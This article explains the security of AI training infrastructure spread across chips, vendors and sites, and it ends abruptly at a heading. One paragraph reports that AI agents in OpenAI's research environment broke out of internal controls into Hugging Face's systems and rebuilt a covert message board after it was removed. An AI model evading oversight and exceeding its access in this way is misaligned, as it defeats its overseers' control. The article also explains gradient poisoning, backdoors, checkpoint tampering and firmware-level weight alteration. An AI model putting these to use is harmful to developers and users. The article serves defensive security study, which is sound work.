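# Security of AI training infrastructure spread across different hardware, vendors and locations

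## What is a training fleet made of, and how is it spread out?

A training fleet is all the machines, networks and sites, owned or rented, that one organisation uses to train large AI models. In late 2026 the largest fleets hold hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Several leading developers buy chips of more than one design, use servers from more than one manufacturer and rent capacity from several cloud companies at once.

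The security of a training fleet depends on who can read the model, change it or stop its training without permission, and on whether the operator would notice. Variety matters because each protective measure applies to a particular product or place. A fix for one manufacturer's server does not protect another's, and a rule about who may enter a building binds only the company that runs it. But a flaw in one product exposes only the machines that contain it. Whether a mixed fleet is more or less secure than a uniform one depends on how these effects balance, which can't be judged without knowing what the fleet is made of.

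### Inside one node

A node is one server. For AI training, it usually holds several accelerators (often eight), which are chips built for AI arithmetic. Nvidia and AMD call their accelerators GPUs, Google designs TPUs, and Amazon designs Trainium chips. Stacks of fast memory beside each accelerator hold its share of the model while it calculates.

An ordinary processor, the CPU, runs the node's operating system, fetches training data and hands work to the accelerators. When the power comes on, the UEFI runs first, preparing the hardware and loading the operating system. The UEFI is firmware, meaning software that is stored in a device and runs beneath the operating system. Several components within one accelerator typically have their own firmware, as Petrie and Aarne (2025) point out in *Part II*, a technical report on building verification into AI hardware.

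The baseboard management controller (BMC), which sits beside the CPU, is a small separate computer with its own processor, memory and network connection. Technicians use it to switch the server on, read its temperatures or reinstall its operating system remotely, and it works even when the server is off. Whoever controls the BMC controls the server from below the operating system, so flaws in BMCs are serious.

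Many nodes also contain a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor and operating system. Cloud companies use DPUs to isolate customers from each other. A customer who rents a whole server controls its operating system and could switch off any rule enforced there, but not the rules enforced on the DPU.

The nodes are connected by the fabric, the fast internal network that accelerators use to exchange results during training. Separate storage servers hold the training data and saved copies of the model. A scheduler, usually the open-source program Slurm or Kubernetes, assigns jobs to nodes.

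| Part | Firmware or software it carries | Usual suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | Firmware for start-up, power and memory | Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon; memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron |
| CPU | Microcode, which corrects the processor's own behaviour | Intel, AMD, Nvidia |
| Server board | UEFI | The server maker, often on top of code from AMI or Insyde |
| BMC | A small but complete operating system | The server maker, often with a chip from Aspeed and code from AMI or the open-source OpenBMC project |
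| DPU | Start-up firmware and an operating system | Nvidia, AMD; Amazon for its own cloud |
| Fabric cards and switches | Device firmware; switches also run an operating system | Nvidia, Broadcom, Arista |
| Drives | Controller firmware | Samsung, Solidigm, Micron |
| Scheduler | Ordinary software, no firmware | Open-source projects, cloud companies |

A node with eight accelerators, eight fabric cards, eight drives, one UEFI, one BMC and one DPU has 27 separate pieces of firmware, not counting switches or power supplies. A fleet of 100,000 accelerators needs 12,500 such nodes, so it has about 337,500 pieces of firmware, any of which can be out of date or altered.

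The operator can write almost none of this code because of two protections that Petrie and Aarne describe. With secure boot, a device runs only firmware that bears its manufacturer's cryptographic signature. With rollback protection, the device also rejects firmware with a version number below a minimum stored in secure memory, so nobody can reinstall an old version with a known flaw. Both keep intruders out, though Petrie and Aarne note that an attacker with physical access can sometimes disturb a chip's power supply and make the signature check pass wrongly. The protections also leave the operator dependent on each manufacturer for every fix to its firmware. Several companies make the components of even a single accelerator, so a fleet that looks uniform still depends on many suppliers.

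### One training step

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, in steps until the model's outputs fit the training data. A worker is a group of accelerators that between them hold one copy of the model. In synchronous training, all workers take each step together.

At the start of a step every worker has the same weights and receives a different batch of data. It runs the batch through the model, measures the error and computes a gradient: for each weight, how the error would change if that weight moved a little, and hence a proposed change to the weight. The workers then send their gradients over the fabric and average them. Finally each worker applies the same average to its own copy, so that all copies stay identical. In the simplest version the rule for one weight *w*, with *N* workers, is

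*w*(new) = *w*(old) − *r* × (*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ) / *N*

where *g*₁ to *g*ₙ are the gradients the *N* workers found and *r*, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Suppose four workers find 0.2, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3. The average is 0.25. With a learning rate of 0.01, a weight of 0.8000 becomes 0.7975. A large run repeats this for every weight, a great many times.

Two features of the procedure matter for security. First, each worker's result enters every other worker's copy of the model, so a wrong number from one machine spreads to all of them. Second, every worker must wait for the slowest one. If a run uses 20,000 accelerators and a step normally takes ten seconds, one accelerator that needs twelve leaves the rest idle for two seconds each, wasting about eleven hours of accelerator time in a single step. Low-communication training relaxes this synchronization by letting groups of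 machines work alone for many steps between exchanges of results.

The training run periodically saves a checkpoint to storage, containing the weights and the other numbers needed to restart. A common arrangement uses about 14 bytes per weight: 2 for the working copy, 4 for a more precise copy, and 8 for two running averages used by the update rule. A checkpoint for a model with a trillion weights is therefore about 14 terabytes. Someone who only wants to use the model needs just the 2-terabyte working copy, which fits on one ordinary drive.

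### Four kinds of spread

Fleets differ first in their chips. AMD accelerators need different drivers, firmware and low-level programs from Nvidia accelerators, and the two vendors' security features work differently.

The same chip can also sit in servers from different makers. A Dell server and a Supermicro server with identical Nvidia accelerators have different boards, BMCs and UEFIs, and each company publishes its own security advisories for them. Two servers of the same model also differ once only one of them has received an update. A configuration is a combination of accelerator, server board and firmware versions. Four accelerator families, each in servers from two makers, give eight kinds of machine. If two versions each of the accelerator firmware, UEFI and BMC firmware are in use, there can be up to 8 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 64 configurations. Security staff have to find out which of these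 their fleet contains, since a real fleet will not contain all of them.

Fleets also vary in who operates the machines. A developer may run its own, rent them from a large cloud company such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft, or rent them from a neocloud, a newer company whose main business is renting out accelerators. *SoK* (Banerjee, Sahu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on AI systems, lists the parties a user has to trust. These include hardware manufacturers, because they control the design and the supply chain, and platform owners, because they may have privileged software access and can physically reach the machines. A developer that rents from six companies therefore has to trust six platform owners, instead of only itself as it would if it used a single site of its own.

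Lastly, a fleet can be spread across locations. Sites in different regions have different staff, laws and neighbours, and data sent between them travels outside the buildings.

Training fleets tend to spread across hardware, vendors and locations at the same time. A developer that signs a contract with a new neocloud to get more accelerators of a type it already uses can also end up with an unfamiliar server maker, new administrators and a site in another country.

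### Documented fleets in late 2026

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has the fullest public record of its training fleet because it published a prospectus in October 2026 before selling shares. In April it had stated that it trains and runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs, and AMD has since become its fourth chip supplier. James (2026), in *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs*, reported that Anthropic already used AMD's earlier MI355X and that the first gigawatt of the new chips should arrive in the first half of 2027. According to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, the prospectus describes software, built over years, that assigns work to whichever of the four chip families suits it, across several cloud companies. The mix seems likely to last, since Anthropic has committed to running its models on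 Trainium for the next decade.

The company's stated reasons are cost, less dependence on any one supplier and "greater resilience" for customers. Resilience here means continuity of service, so the claim is not evidence that the mixture resists attack better.

The work of rewriting software for each new chip has discouraged developers from mixing chip types, but that work is shrinking. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*, reported that one of Anthropic's models did in about three days what had taken up to twelve months. Those three days covered prompt processing for one model, which is part of running a finished model, and training is more demanding. But if the trend holds, a developer will be able to add a chip family faster than its security staff can learn that family's firmware.

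*Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta adapted its systems for training on AMD GPUs, within a fleet that also includes Nvidia GPUs and Meta's own MTIA chips. Meta wanted to lower costs and depend less on one vendor. Some developers have diversified less. Google DeepMind has long relied on Google's TPUs, and the chip that OpenAI developed with Broadcom is for running models, not training them, according to 鲍's *Anthropic自研芯片落子*, a report on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

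The clearest company statement about a cluster that spans several sites concerns Project Rainier, which Amazon built for Anthropic. In October 2025, Anthropic described it as a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips "across multiple U.S. data centers". This does not establish that a single synchronous run spans sites, since a cluster can also run many separate jobs, each inside one building.

Even the richest companies now commonly rent from neoclouds. *Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026), a study by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon among the customers. Some neoclouds are very new. Anthropic signed a $10 billion agreement with Volta Infra when that company was seven months old, according to *Anthropic's scramble for compute is reshaping how AI labs finance their chips* (Hsiao, 2026). *AI* (Parekh, 2026),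 a commentary on the draft prospectus, lists Anthropic's commitments as $111 billion to Google's cloud, $110 billion to Amazon's, $31 billion to Microsoft and up to $86 billion to two neoclouds, Nscale and Lambda. The neoclouds account for about a quarter of the total. These commitments are for computing in general, so they show the scale of the renting but give little indication of how much training happens where.

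Nanos and colleagues report that leading developers generally rent bare metal from neoclouds, meaning whole servers without the provider's own software layer, and give the provider only read access to the systems they run there. This limits what the provider's administrators can do through software, but its technicians still have physical access to the machines.

The distinction between owned and rented sites has also blurred. Through a programme called Anthropic Direct, Anthropic is setting up its own data centres to depend less on cloud companies that compete with it. Yet under the arrangement Forlini describes, outside partners find the land and power, manage the buildings day to day and lease the computing to Anthropic, for $125.2 billion in rent over five years. Sites that Anthropic calls its own can therefore still be staffed by another company. Global Data Center Hub (2026) reports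 in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* that Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had yet to begin.

Outsiders cannot easily list who hosts what. Park, writing for the trade outlet Forkast, traces Anthropic's supply of computing across three continents and names a SpaceX site in Memphis. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares Anthropic's amended prospectus with its partners' filings and finds only four of eighteen relationships named on both sides. The prospectus does not mention Akamai, to which Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion. Such omissions may have commercial reasons and may even help security by hiding targets, but they also mean that customers, investors and regulators have to take the developer's word for how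 it has checked its hosts.

### What an attacker wants

Security specialists usually sort harm into losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and Banerjee and colleagues classify attacks on AI systems the same way. Applied to a training fleet, this scheme gives three aims, and a fourth overlaps with all of them.

*Stealing the weights.* The weights are the product of the whole run, and a stolen copy works as well as the original. They sit in storage as checkpoints and in accelerator memory during training, and they cross the fabric whenever machines exchange parts of the model.

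An attacker may alter the model by tampering with the training data, the gradients or a checkpoint. This may make the model worse or give it a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. The developer then distributes the altered model in its own product.

Synchronous training makes a run easy to stop, because the failure of one worker can halt all of them. If a run on 20,000 accelerators saves a checkpoint every half hour, a halt at a random moment loses fifteen minutes of work on average, or 5,000 accelerator-hours, and restarting takes more time. An attacker who can cause such halts at will, and make them look like ordinary hardware faults, can delay a competitor for a long time.

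Some intruders stay hidden and take nothing until the model is worth stealing. Firmware is a good place for them to hide, because reinstalling the operating system leaves it untouched. An operator who sees no theft, damage or interruption therefore can't conclude that the fleet is free of intruders.

How far an attacker gets depends on the access they start with. Banerjee and colleagues distinguish remote software access, privileged software access, access to hardware measurements from a machine shared with the victim, and physical access. In a fleet with many operators, different people hold these kinds of access, such as a customer of the same cloud, an administrator at the provider, and a technician in the server hall.

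### How strong an attacker?

A defence that stops a bored student may not slow an intelligence service, so a statement about security means little until it names the opponent. In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research organisation RAND supplied a scale for this in *Securing AI Model Weights*. They identified 38 distinct ways of attacking a developer's weights and estimated which kinds of attacker could carry out each one, as the security company Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from a co-author's firm, explains. Five security levels correspond to five grades of attacker:

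- SL1 should stop amateurs.
- SL2 should stop professionals who look for easy targets and spend little effort on any one of them.
- SL3 should stop organised criminal groups and insiders.
- SL4 should stop the routine operations of leading state agencies.
- SL5 should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable ones.

The scale covers only the theft of weights, the first of the four aims. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* later extended the approach to research ideas and listed 44 methods of attack. Ideas are harder to guard than weights because they are spread across code, documents and people's heads, and a short conversation can reveal one. Sabotage of a training run does not fit neatly into either list.

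A broader attempt began in March 2025, when engineers and security strategists founded the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with staff from the AI companies, government specialists and data-centre operators. In the group's first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) set out requirements for confidentiality, integrity and availability, aiming to make it possible for developers to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. They assume an attacker as capable as about 1,000 experts who are years ahead of public knowledge, work for years with up to $1 billion, and can draw on access that a state has built up over decades.

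Thiergart and colleagues also count AI models as possible insiders, since a model might sabotage research or copy itself out, but the first draft contains no measures specific to that case. Four months after the draft was published, OpenAI disclosed that models in its research environment had broken through its internal controls and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. According to a timeline by Nanos and colleagues, OpenAI found and cleared the agents' covert message board on 4 July 2026, but the agents had set it up again by 8 July.

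## What can an attacker do from one compromised machine?

An attacker who controls one node in a synchronous training run can feed false gradients into the average, copy or replace weights and checkpoints, use the node's passwords and keys on other machines, or stall the whole job. This assumes the attacker controls the node's operating system and everything its accelerators send over the fabric. These attacks are easier because engineers generally write training software on the assumption that no worker has been compromised. Checking each worker's results would slow down a run that is already very expensive.

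### Moving the average

Each step uses the mean of the workers' gradients. If one of *n* workers adds *n* × *d* to its own, that mean becomes

(*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ + *n* × *d*) / *n* = mean + *d*

A single worker can therefore move the average by any amount *d*, however many honest workers there are. In the earlier example with four workers, the average was 0.25. The last worker can change it to −0.25, a shift of *d* = −0.5, by adding 4 × (−0.5) = −2 to its true value of 0.3 and sending −1.7. The weight then rises from 0.8000 to 0.8025 instead of falling to 0.7975.

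In a larger run, the false number has to be larger. The increase depends on the number of workers, which is smaller than the number of accelerators because many accelerators make up one worker. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 GPUs. In the main phase, these formed only 128 workers of 128 GPUs each, so an attacker would have had to multiply by 128.

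An attacker doesn't always need to multiply its gradients. Large training runs usually have no central machine that adds up the gradients. The nodes pass partial sums around, and each node completes the sum for one slice of the weights before sending it to the rest. Often it also updates that slice and sends out the new weights. A compromised node can therefore directly falsify the sum or the new weights for its slice. If 2,048 nodes evenly divide a model of 405 billion weights, each handles nearly 200 million.

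Most large runs use gradient clipping, which limits the damage from very large values. If the length of the averaged gradient (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) exceeds a limit *c*, the software scales the gradient down to length *c*. Suppose the limit is 1, the honest average has length 0.5, and an attacker adds a shift of length 100. Clipping divides everything by about 100, so the honest part shrinks from 0.5 to 0.005 and nearly all of the step goes where the attacker wants. Clipping each worker's gradient before averaging would be stronger, since one of *n* workers could then contribute at most *c*/*n*. But it distorts honest gradients, and it doesn't help if the attacker changes a slice after the sum is complete.

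The update rule also gives some protection. Most developers of language models use a rule called Adam, which divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running measure of the gradient's recent size. With common settings (0.9 and 0.95 for the two averages), one enormous false gradient moves a weight only a small amount, about 0.45 times the learning rate immediately and about six times the learning rate in total as the averages fade. However, a gradient 1,000 times the normal size inflates the measure of size for about 200 steps, and during that time genuine gradients move the weight less than they should.

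Engineers can also compare the workers' gradients and reject outliers. This should catch a value 128 times too large, but honest workers' gradients also differ because each worker has different data, and an attacker can stay within that range. Suppose the honest gradients for one weight have a standard deviation of *s*, and the attacker shifts its own gradient by *s*. With 128 workers, this moves the average by *s*/128. The average also varies by chance by about *s*/√128 at each step, eleven times as much, so nobody will see the shift in a single step. But the shift always points the same way, while the chance variation partly cancels out. Over *T* steps, the shift adds up to *T* × *s*/128 and the variation to √*T* × *s*/√128. The two are equal after 128 steps, and after 12,800 steps the shift is ten times as large.

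This calculation overstates the attacker's power over the model's ordinary behaviour, because once the weights drift, gradients from the honest workers start to pull them back. Those gradients do much less to remove a backdoor if its trigger never occurs in the honest workers' data. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues demonstrated this in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) for models that many users' devices train together. A participant chosen for a single round could scale up its contribution and immediately give the shared model a working backdoor. Researchers have since designed averaging rules that resist such participants, mainly for training among parties who don't trust each other.

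### Evidence from faulty chips

No publicly documented attack on a large training run appears to have used false gradients, but faulty chips regularly send wrong numbers into training runs. Silent data corruption occurs when faulty hardware produces a wrong result without raising an error, so the software passes the result on as usual.

During 54 days of training Llama 3, Meta's engineers counted 419 unexpected interruptions. Faulty GPUs caused 148 and the GPUs' fast memory caused 72. Silent data corruption caused six, or one every nine days, but that includes only the cases the engineers found. Google's Gemini team likewise expected silent corruption to affect training every week or two (*Gemini*, 2023).

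*Gemini 2.5* (Comanici, Bieber and colleagues, 2025) gives more recent figures. While the model was training, the software immediately repeated any step with suspicious measurements and compared the results from each chip. It repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of the repeats confirmed a real hardware fault. That is about 15 corrupted steps in every 100,000, with around 16 false alarms for each real fault. Google's engineers could usually identify a chip with intermittent faults within minutes, but only when a step looked suspicious, so the rate of corrupted steps is a minimum.

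*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) studied hardware errors that go unnoticed during training. It compared the same training on healthy nodes and on nodes that a cloud company's automatic checks had withdrawn from production. The software made every calculation repeatable, so any difference had to come from the hardware. The errors varied from node to node, and most had only a small effect on the gradients. Yet the models trained on faulty nodes ended up with different weights, and in some cases the loss, the measure of the model's error, jumped suddenly. A normal loss curve is therefore weak evidence that all the calculations behind it were right.

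*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) covers faults in models of 60 million to 1.3 billion weights. Some faults produced NaN ("not a number"), the marker a computer stores for an undefined result. Any sum that includes a NaN is itself NaN, so one can spoil the average for every worker in a single step. Other faults caused brief jumps in the loss or the gradient, and some permanently changed the weights. Altenbernd and colleagues found that watching for suspicious updates and recomputing the latest step could largely undo the harm.

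Where a fault occurs also matters. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) injected faults into two models of about a billion weights or fewer. While the model was processing its input, lasting deviations came from faults in the part of the calculation that determines which earlier words affect the current one. While it was computing gradients, the location of the fault mattered much less than the size of the numbers. Their protection recomputes the sensitive part and rescales gradients. This kept training close to normal and added 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time.

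An attacker can choose the fault that does the most harm, which may be a change to a single bit. Computers store a model's weight as a group of digits and an exponent, which sets how far to shift them. In one common 16-bit format, changing the top bit of the exponent turns 0.5 into 32,768. In a small experiment at the University of Toronto, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar caused such changes in the memory of an Nvidia RTX A6000 through electrical interference from neighbouring memory, according to the university's *How three U of T researchers discovered a GPU vulnerability*. Osborne (2026) reports in *AI's hidden attack surface* that a single changed bit cut one model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. The model had already finished training, and the A6000 is a workstation card, whereas accelerators for large training runs use a different type of memory and normally run with error correction, which repairs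 single changed bits.

Remedies for accidental faults work less well against an attacker. Recomputing a step on the same node helps if the fault was momentary, but an attacker who controls the node can return the same false answer twice, so another machine has to repeat the work. In a mixed fleet, that machine should have the same configuration, because different chips round numbers differently and even their correct results won't match exactly.

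### Reading and replacing the weights

An attacker who reads one node's memory can steal only part of a large model, because the model doesn't fit on one node and developers divide its weights among several, which is called sharding. In the Llama 3 run, each worker consisted of 16 nodes, and each node held about a sixteenth of the model's layers. The whole model takes 810 gigabytes at 2 bytes per weight, so the attacker would get about 51 gigabytes from one node. For a complete copy, they would need to read 16 nodes, one for each part of the model.

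How much protection sharding gives depends on the kind of sharding. In fully sharded training, another common method, each machine stores a small slice of every layer. Before a layer's calculation, the machines send each other their slices, so each machine briefly has the whole layer, which it then deletes. Every machine therefore receives the complete model during one training step, and an attacker on any of them can save each layer as it arrives. A model with a trillion weights is 2 terabytes, which takes about four and a half hours to send out at one gigabit per second.

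Developers also bring the full set of weights together outside the training step when they save checkpoints, test a partly trained model on a smaller group of machines, and prepare the model for customers. Each node has to write its own part of each checkpoint and read checkpoints after a restart. The simplest storage arrangement gives every node access to the entire checkpoint folder, which lets an attacker copy the whole model from one compromised node even if the weights are sharded across many.

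Write access is more dangerous still, because an attacker can alter a checkpoint and wait for the run to restart from it. Every worker then loads the altered weights. Clipping and gradient checks don't apply, since these weights don't pass through gradient averaging. Some checkpoint formats can also contain code that runs when a machine loads the file, which would give the attacker control of every node that restarts. Formats that hold only numbers remove this risk. To detect altered weights, a developer can record a cryptographic fingerprint of each checkpoint somewhere the training nodes can't alter.

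### Shared credentials and the ShadowRay attacks

Nodes need passwords, keys and access tokens to fetch data, save checkpoints, download software and receive jobs. Since all nodes in a job run the same software, operators often give them the same credentials. An attacker who steals the credentials from one node can log in to the others, or to the storage and cloud accounts they use, without finding another flaw.

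An attacker inside the cluster may not need a password. According to the security policy of PyTorch, the most widely used training library, its tools for linking machines don't check who is connecting and don't encrypt messages, for reasons of speed. Anyone who can reach the network these tools use can run code on the nodes. PyTorch's developers therefore tell operators to use the tools only on a closed internal network. Security then depends entirely on keeping attackers out of that network, and an attacker who has compromised one node is already inside it.

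Attackers have targeted Ray clusters whose operators left this boundary open. Ray is an open-source program that many companies use to distribute the work of training and running models across machines. It was designed to accept jobs without a login. Anyscale, the company that maintains Ray, disputed that this was a flaw, since operators were supposed to keep Ray on a trusted network, but many operators put it on the public internet.

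In *ShadowRay* (2024), the security company Oligo reported that intruders had been using this opening for about seven months and had compromised hundreds of clusters. A job sent to one machine could reach the rest of the cluster. Besides computing power, the intruders had access to database passwords, keys for logging in to other machines, and tokens for cloud accounts and for services such as OpenAI, Hugging Face and Slack. They could also have altered models, but they mostly mined cryptocurrency.

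Oligo's *ShadowRay 2.0* (2025) describes a second campaign, in which attackers used hijacked clusters to find and infect others, and kept processor use to about 60% so that owners were less likely to notice. By then Oligo counted more than 230,000 Ray servers exposed to the internet, up from a few thousand during the first campaign. Anyscale added an optional login token in late 2025. These incidents show that attackers with fairly ordinary skills have held positions from which they could have stolen or changed models, and that many owners did not notice for months. They are not evidence of a break-in at a leading developer's main training cluster.

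### Stalling the run

Stopping a synchronous run takes the least skill, because the attacker's node only has to stop sending results. Hiding the cause is not much harder. The Llama 3 run was interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or about 7.8 times a day. If an attacker added one interruption a day, the average would rise to 8.8, but the daily number already varies by about 2.8 (the square root of 7.8) by chance, so an engineer would need weeks of records to become suspicious.

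One halt a day does limited damage, however. In the earlier example of 20,000 accelerators, each halt lost 5,000 accelerator-hours on average, about 1% of a day's work, plus the time to restart. A steady slowdown can do more. If one node takes 5% longer on every step, the whole run takes 5% longer, and 54 days of training become nearly 57. Meta's engineers found that their run's speed varied by 1% to 2% over the day because of midday heat, so a slowdown of that size would be hard to distinguish from the effect of heat. The engineers also built tools to find slow machines.

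Developers have since made halts shorter. Comanici and colleagues describe how Google's software for Gemini 2.5 could drop a failed group of chips and continue with the rest. Each interruption then lasted tens of seconds, whereas waiting for replacement machines had taken ten minutes or more. This helps equally against attackers and broken hardware. A node that fails repeatedly is also removed from the job, so an attacker who wants to cause many halts needs many nodes.

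### The Eclypsium demonstration

In the attacks described so far, the attacker controls the node's operating system, where security software has at least a chance of finding them. On 29 October 2026, the security company Eclypsium published a demonstration of an attack from below the operating system. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026), Eclypsium's own account, describes the work as a partnership with Nvidia, meant to show how an attack on the infrastructure could change a model's reasoning without traditional security tools detecting it.

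*AI Donanımı Hacklenebilir* (Kalaycı, 2026) describes an attack that researchers studied on an Nvidia computing platform. The attacker first needs access to the data processing unit (DPU) or the baseboard management controller (BMC), and certain protections have to be off. The attacker can then use the DPU to read and change code and data in the server's memory. Network cards and similar devices have direct access to memory so that they can move data quickly without occupying the CPU, and a compromised device can misuse that access without running anything on the server's operating system.

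Eclypsium's researchers changed a model's weights while it was in use. The altered model gave a higher probability that China would invade Taiwan, and it advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home when it should have sent them to a doctor immediately. 何映辰 (2026) reports in *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人* that the attack took less than a minute and users had no sign of it. Eclypsium thinks the method would also work on other makers' hardware, but demonstrated it only on Nvidia's.

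Checking the model file before loading it would not catch this. The report calls the difference between the verified file and the weights in memory an "integrity gap", as quoted in International Business Times' *AI Models Could Be Compromised Into Delivering Misinformation, Research Finds* (2026). Attestation, a signed report of a device's hardware and firmware, could reveal altered firmware on the DPU, but it doesn't normally cover weights that change during use.

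Nvidia's spokesperson replied that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory-access protections block this path, according to 何映辰. The usual protection is a component called an IOMMU, which restricts each device to the parts of memory it needs. The reply fits the conditions that Kalaycı lists, and Eclypsium agrees that the result depends on how operators configure and use their controls. Nvidia and Eclypsium therefore disagree mostly about how often operators leave the protections off, and neither has given a figure. Two independent hardware-security experts reviewed the findings at CNN's request and found them credible and worth taking seriously. Their review supports the method but doesn't show how many servers are open to it.

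Eclypsium has a commercial interest in the answer because it offers AI cloud providers a platform for checking the hardware and firmware of their servers, according to its product page. It also joined Nvidia's programme for start-ups in December 2025 (Eclypsium, 2025). Nvidia has reason to present its own platform as safe when operators configure it properly.

The demonstration involved a finished model answering questions. *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* (Lyngaas, 2026) describes a danger to chatbot users, and *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* (Geller, 2026) refers to the computers that run models. Neither article mentions a test on a training run.

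The same access would probably be harder to use during training. The software usually rewrites the working copy of the weights from a more precise copy at every step, so a change to the working copy alone would last only until the next update. An attacker would have to find and change the precise copy, which may be spread over many nodes, and later training could undo part of the change. If the attack succeeded, though, the altered weights would go into the next checkpoint and then into the developer's product. Reloading the original file removes a change to a finished model, at least until the attacker repeats it.

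An attack on a finished model can also reach training indirectly. Geller quotes Eclypsium's report, which warns that a subtle change could make a model choose "an unsafe dependency" (an insecure piece of outside software) when it writes code. If a developer uses that model to write software for its own cluster, a change on one machine serving the model could introduce a flaw on every training machine.

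## Can the hardware be trusted when it arrives?

A buyer can catch crude or widespread tampering in new hardware, but can't rule out a careful alteration to a few machines. An attacker who alters a server before delivery doesn't need to break in later, because the operator connects the machine to the network fabric and gives it credentials. Court cases and leaked documents have confirmed fraud and tampering late in the supply chain, during resale and shipping. Researchers have built hidden circuits into chips in laboratories, but nobody appears to have publicly documented one in an accelerator.

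### From design to delivery

*Design.* Engineers describe an accelerator's circuits in code, using design software and ready-made circuit blocks from other companies. A dishonest engineer or block supplier could add a hardware Trojan, a hidden circuit that does harm under particular conditions. The Trojan would have to get past the company's reviews and simulations, but comparing the finished chip with its design would not expose it, because the design contains it too.

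*Chip manufacture.* A foundry makes chips to other companies' designs, printing the circuits onto silicon through patterned plates called masks. An attacker there would need expert knowledge of both the design and the manufacturing process to alter the layout without spoiling the chip. Every chip made from the altered masks would then carry the Trojan. The change can be tiny. In *A2* (2016), Yang, Hicks and colleagues at the University of Michigan had a processor made with a Trojan that collected a little electrical charge whenever a nearby wire switched. An unusual sequence of instructions built up enough charge for the Trojan to flip one bit, which gave an ordinary program full control. In normal use the charge leaked away, so routine tests were unlikely to set off the Trojan.

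An inspector can check whether a chip matches its design by stripping it down, photographing its layers under an electron microscope and comparing the images with the design files. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner et al., 2023) tested this method on four chips and detected 37 of the 40 deliberate differences between the chips and their files. The three missed differences were all on the chip with the smallest features, at 28 nanometres, and leading accelerators have much finer ones. The method also destroys the chip and needs design files that accelerator makers don't normally give to customers.

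*Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) says that a Trojan in a GPU or TPU could corrupt a model, insert a backdoor or leak information. The paper bases this on earlier research into what is possible and reports no real-world cases.

A packaging plant mounts the processor chip and its memory stacks on a common base and seals them into one part. Someone there could substitute a component or place a small extra chip on the connections between the processor and memory. X-ray images may reveal either change if the inspector has images of a genuine part for comparison.

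*Board assembly.* Contract manufacturers solder thousands of parts onto each server board. Tampering is easier at this stage than in the silicon itself, since it takes only a doctored part and access to the production line or its deliveries. Attractive targets include the memory chip that holds the BMC's firmware and the connection between the CPU and an accelerator. Smith and Ingram describe the Hermes attack, an experiment in which researchers with physical access extracted entire models from the unencrypted traffic on that connection. An inspector can photograph or X-ray a board and compare it with a reference board, but makers often swap equivalent parts between batches, so many differences will be harmless.

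*Firmware loading.* The factory writes firmware to each device and stores the keys the device will use to check later updates. An attacker needs the manufacturer's signing key to load altered firmware onto a device that checks signatures. In 2023, criminals who had broken into the computer maker MSI published such keys for dozens of its products. An inspector can compare a device's firmware with the official version, but a compromised device may return a clean copy, so a careful inspector reads the memory chip directly. Some devices also support attestation.

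An integrator, often the server maker itself, installs the accelerators, network cards and drives, wires up the racks and tests them. Its technicians have each machine long enough to change any part, firmware version or password. The buyer can compare serial numbers with the suppliers' records, replace every password and reinstall the software. Reinstalling the firmware removes some alterations, but an altered device can report success while keeping its old firmware.

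Anyone who can divert a shipment for a day or two can alter the machines inside, and the label shows which customer will receive them. An internal US National Security Agency document from 2010, which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014, describes staff intercepting network equipment on its way to surveillance targets, installing implants and sending it on. Tamper-evident seals and delivery tracking make interception harder, but an agency experienced in it can probably copy a seal.

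*Resale.* The previous owner of a used machine had unlimited physical access to it. Counterfeits also enter at this stage. A Florida man sentenced in 2024 imported tens of thousands of altered network devices from China and Hong Kong and sold them as new Cisco equipment, some of it to hospitals, schools and the military. Buyers of consumer graphics cards have found cheaper chips relabelled as expensive ones. No similar case involving accelerators in a training fleet appears to be public. The speed tests that operators run before training would probably expose relabelled accelerators, but they would not detect a spy's tampering, which would leave the speed unchanged.

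US limits on exports to China have made the history of some hardware harder to trace. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the Chinese company Huawei allegedly obtained more than two million chips from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC through front companies. Front companies could also hide a machine's earlier owners from its next buyer. This risk matters more for smaller hosts, because the leading developers and large cloud companies mostly buy directly from the makers.

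### The Supermicro allegations

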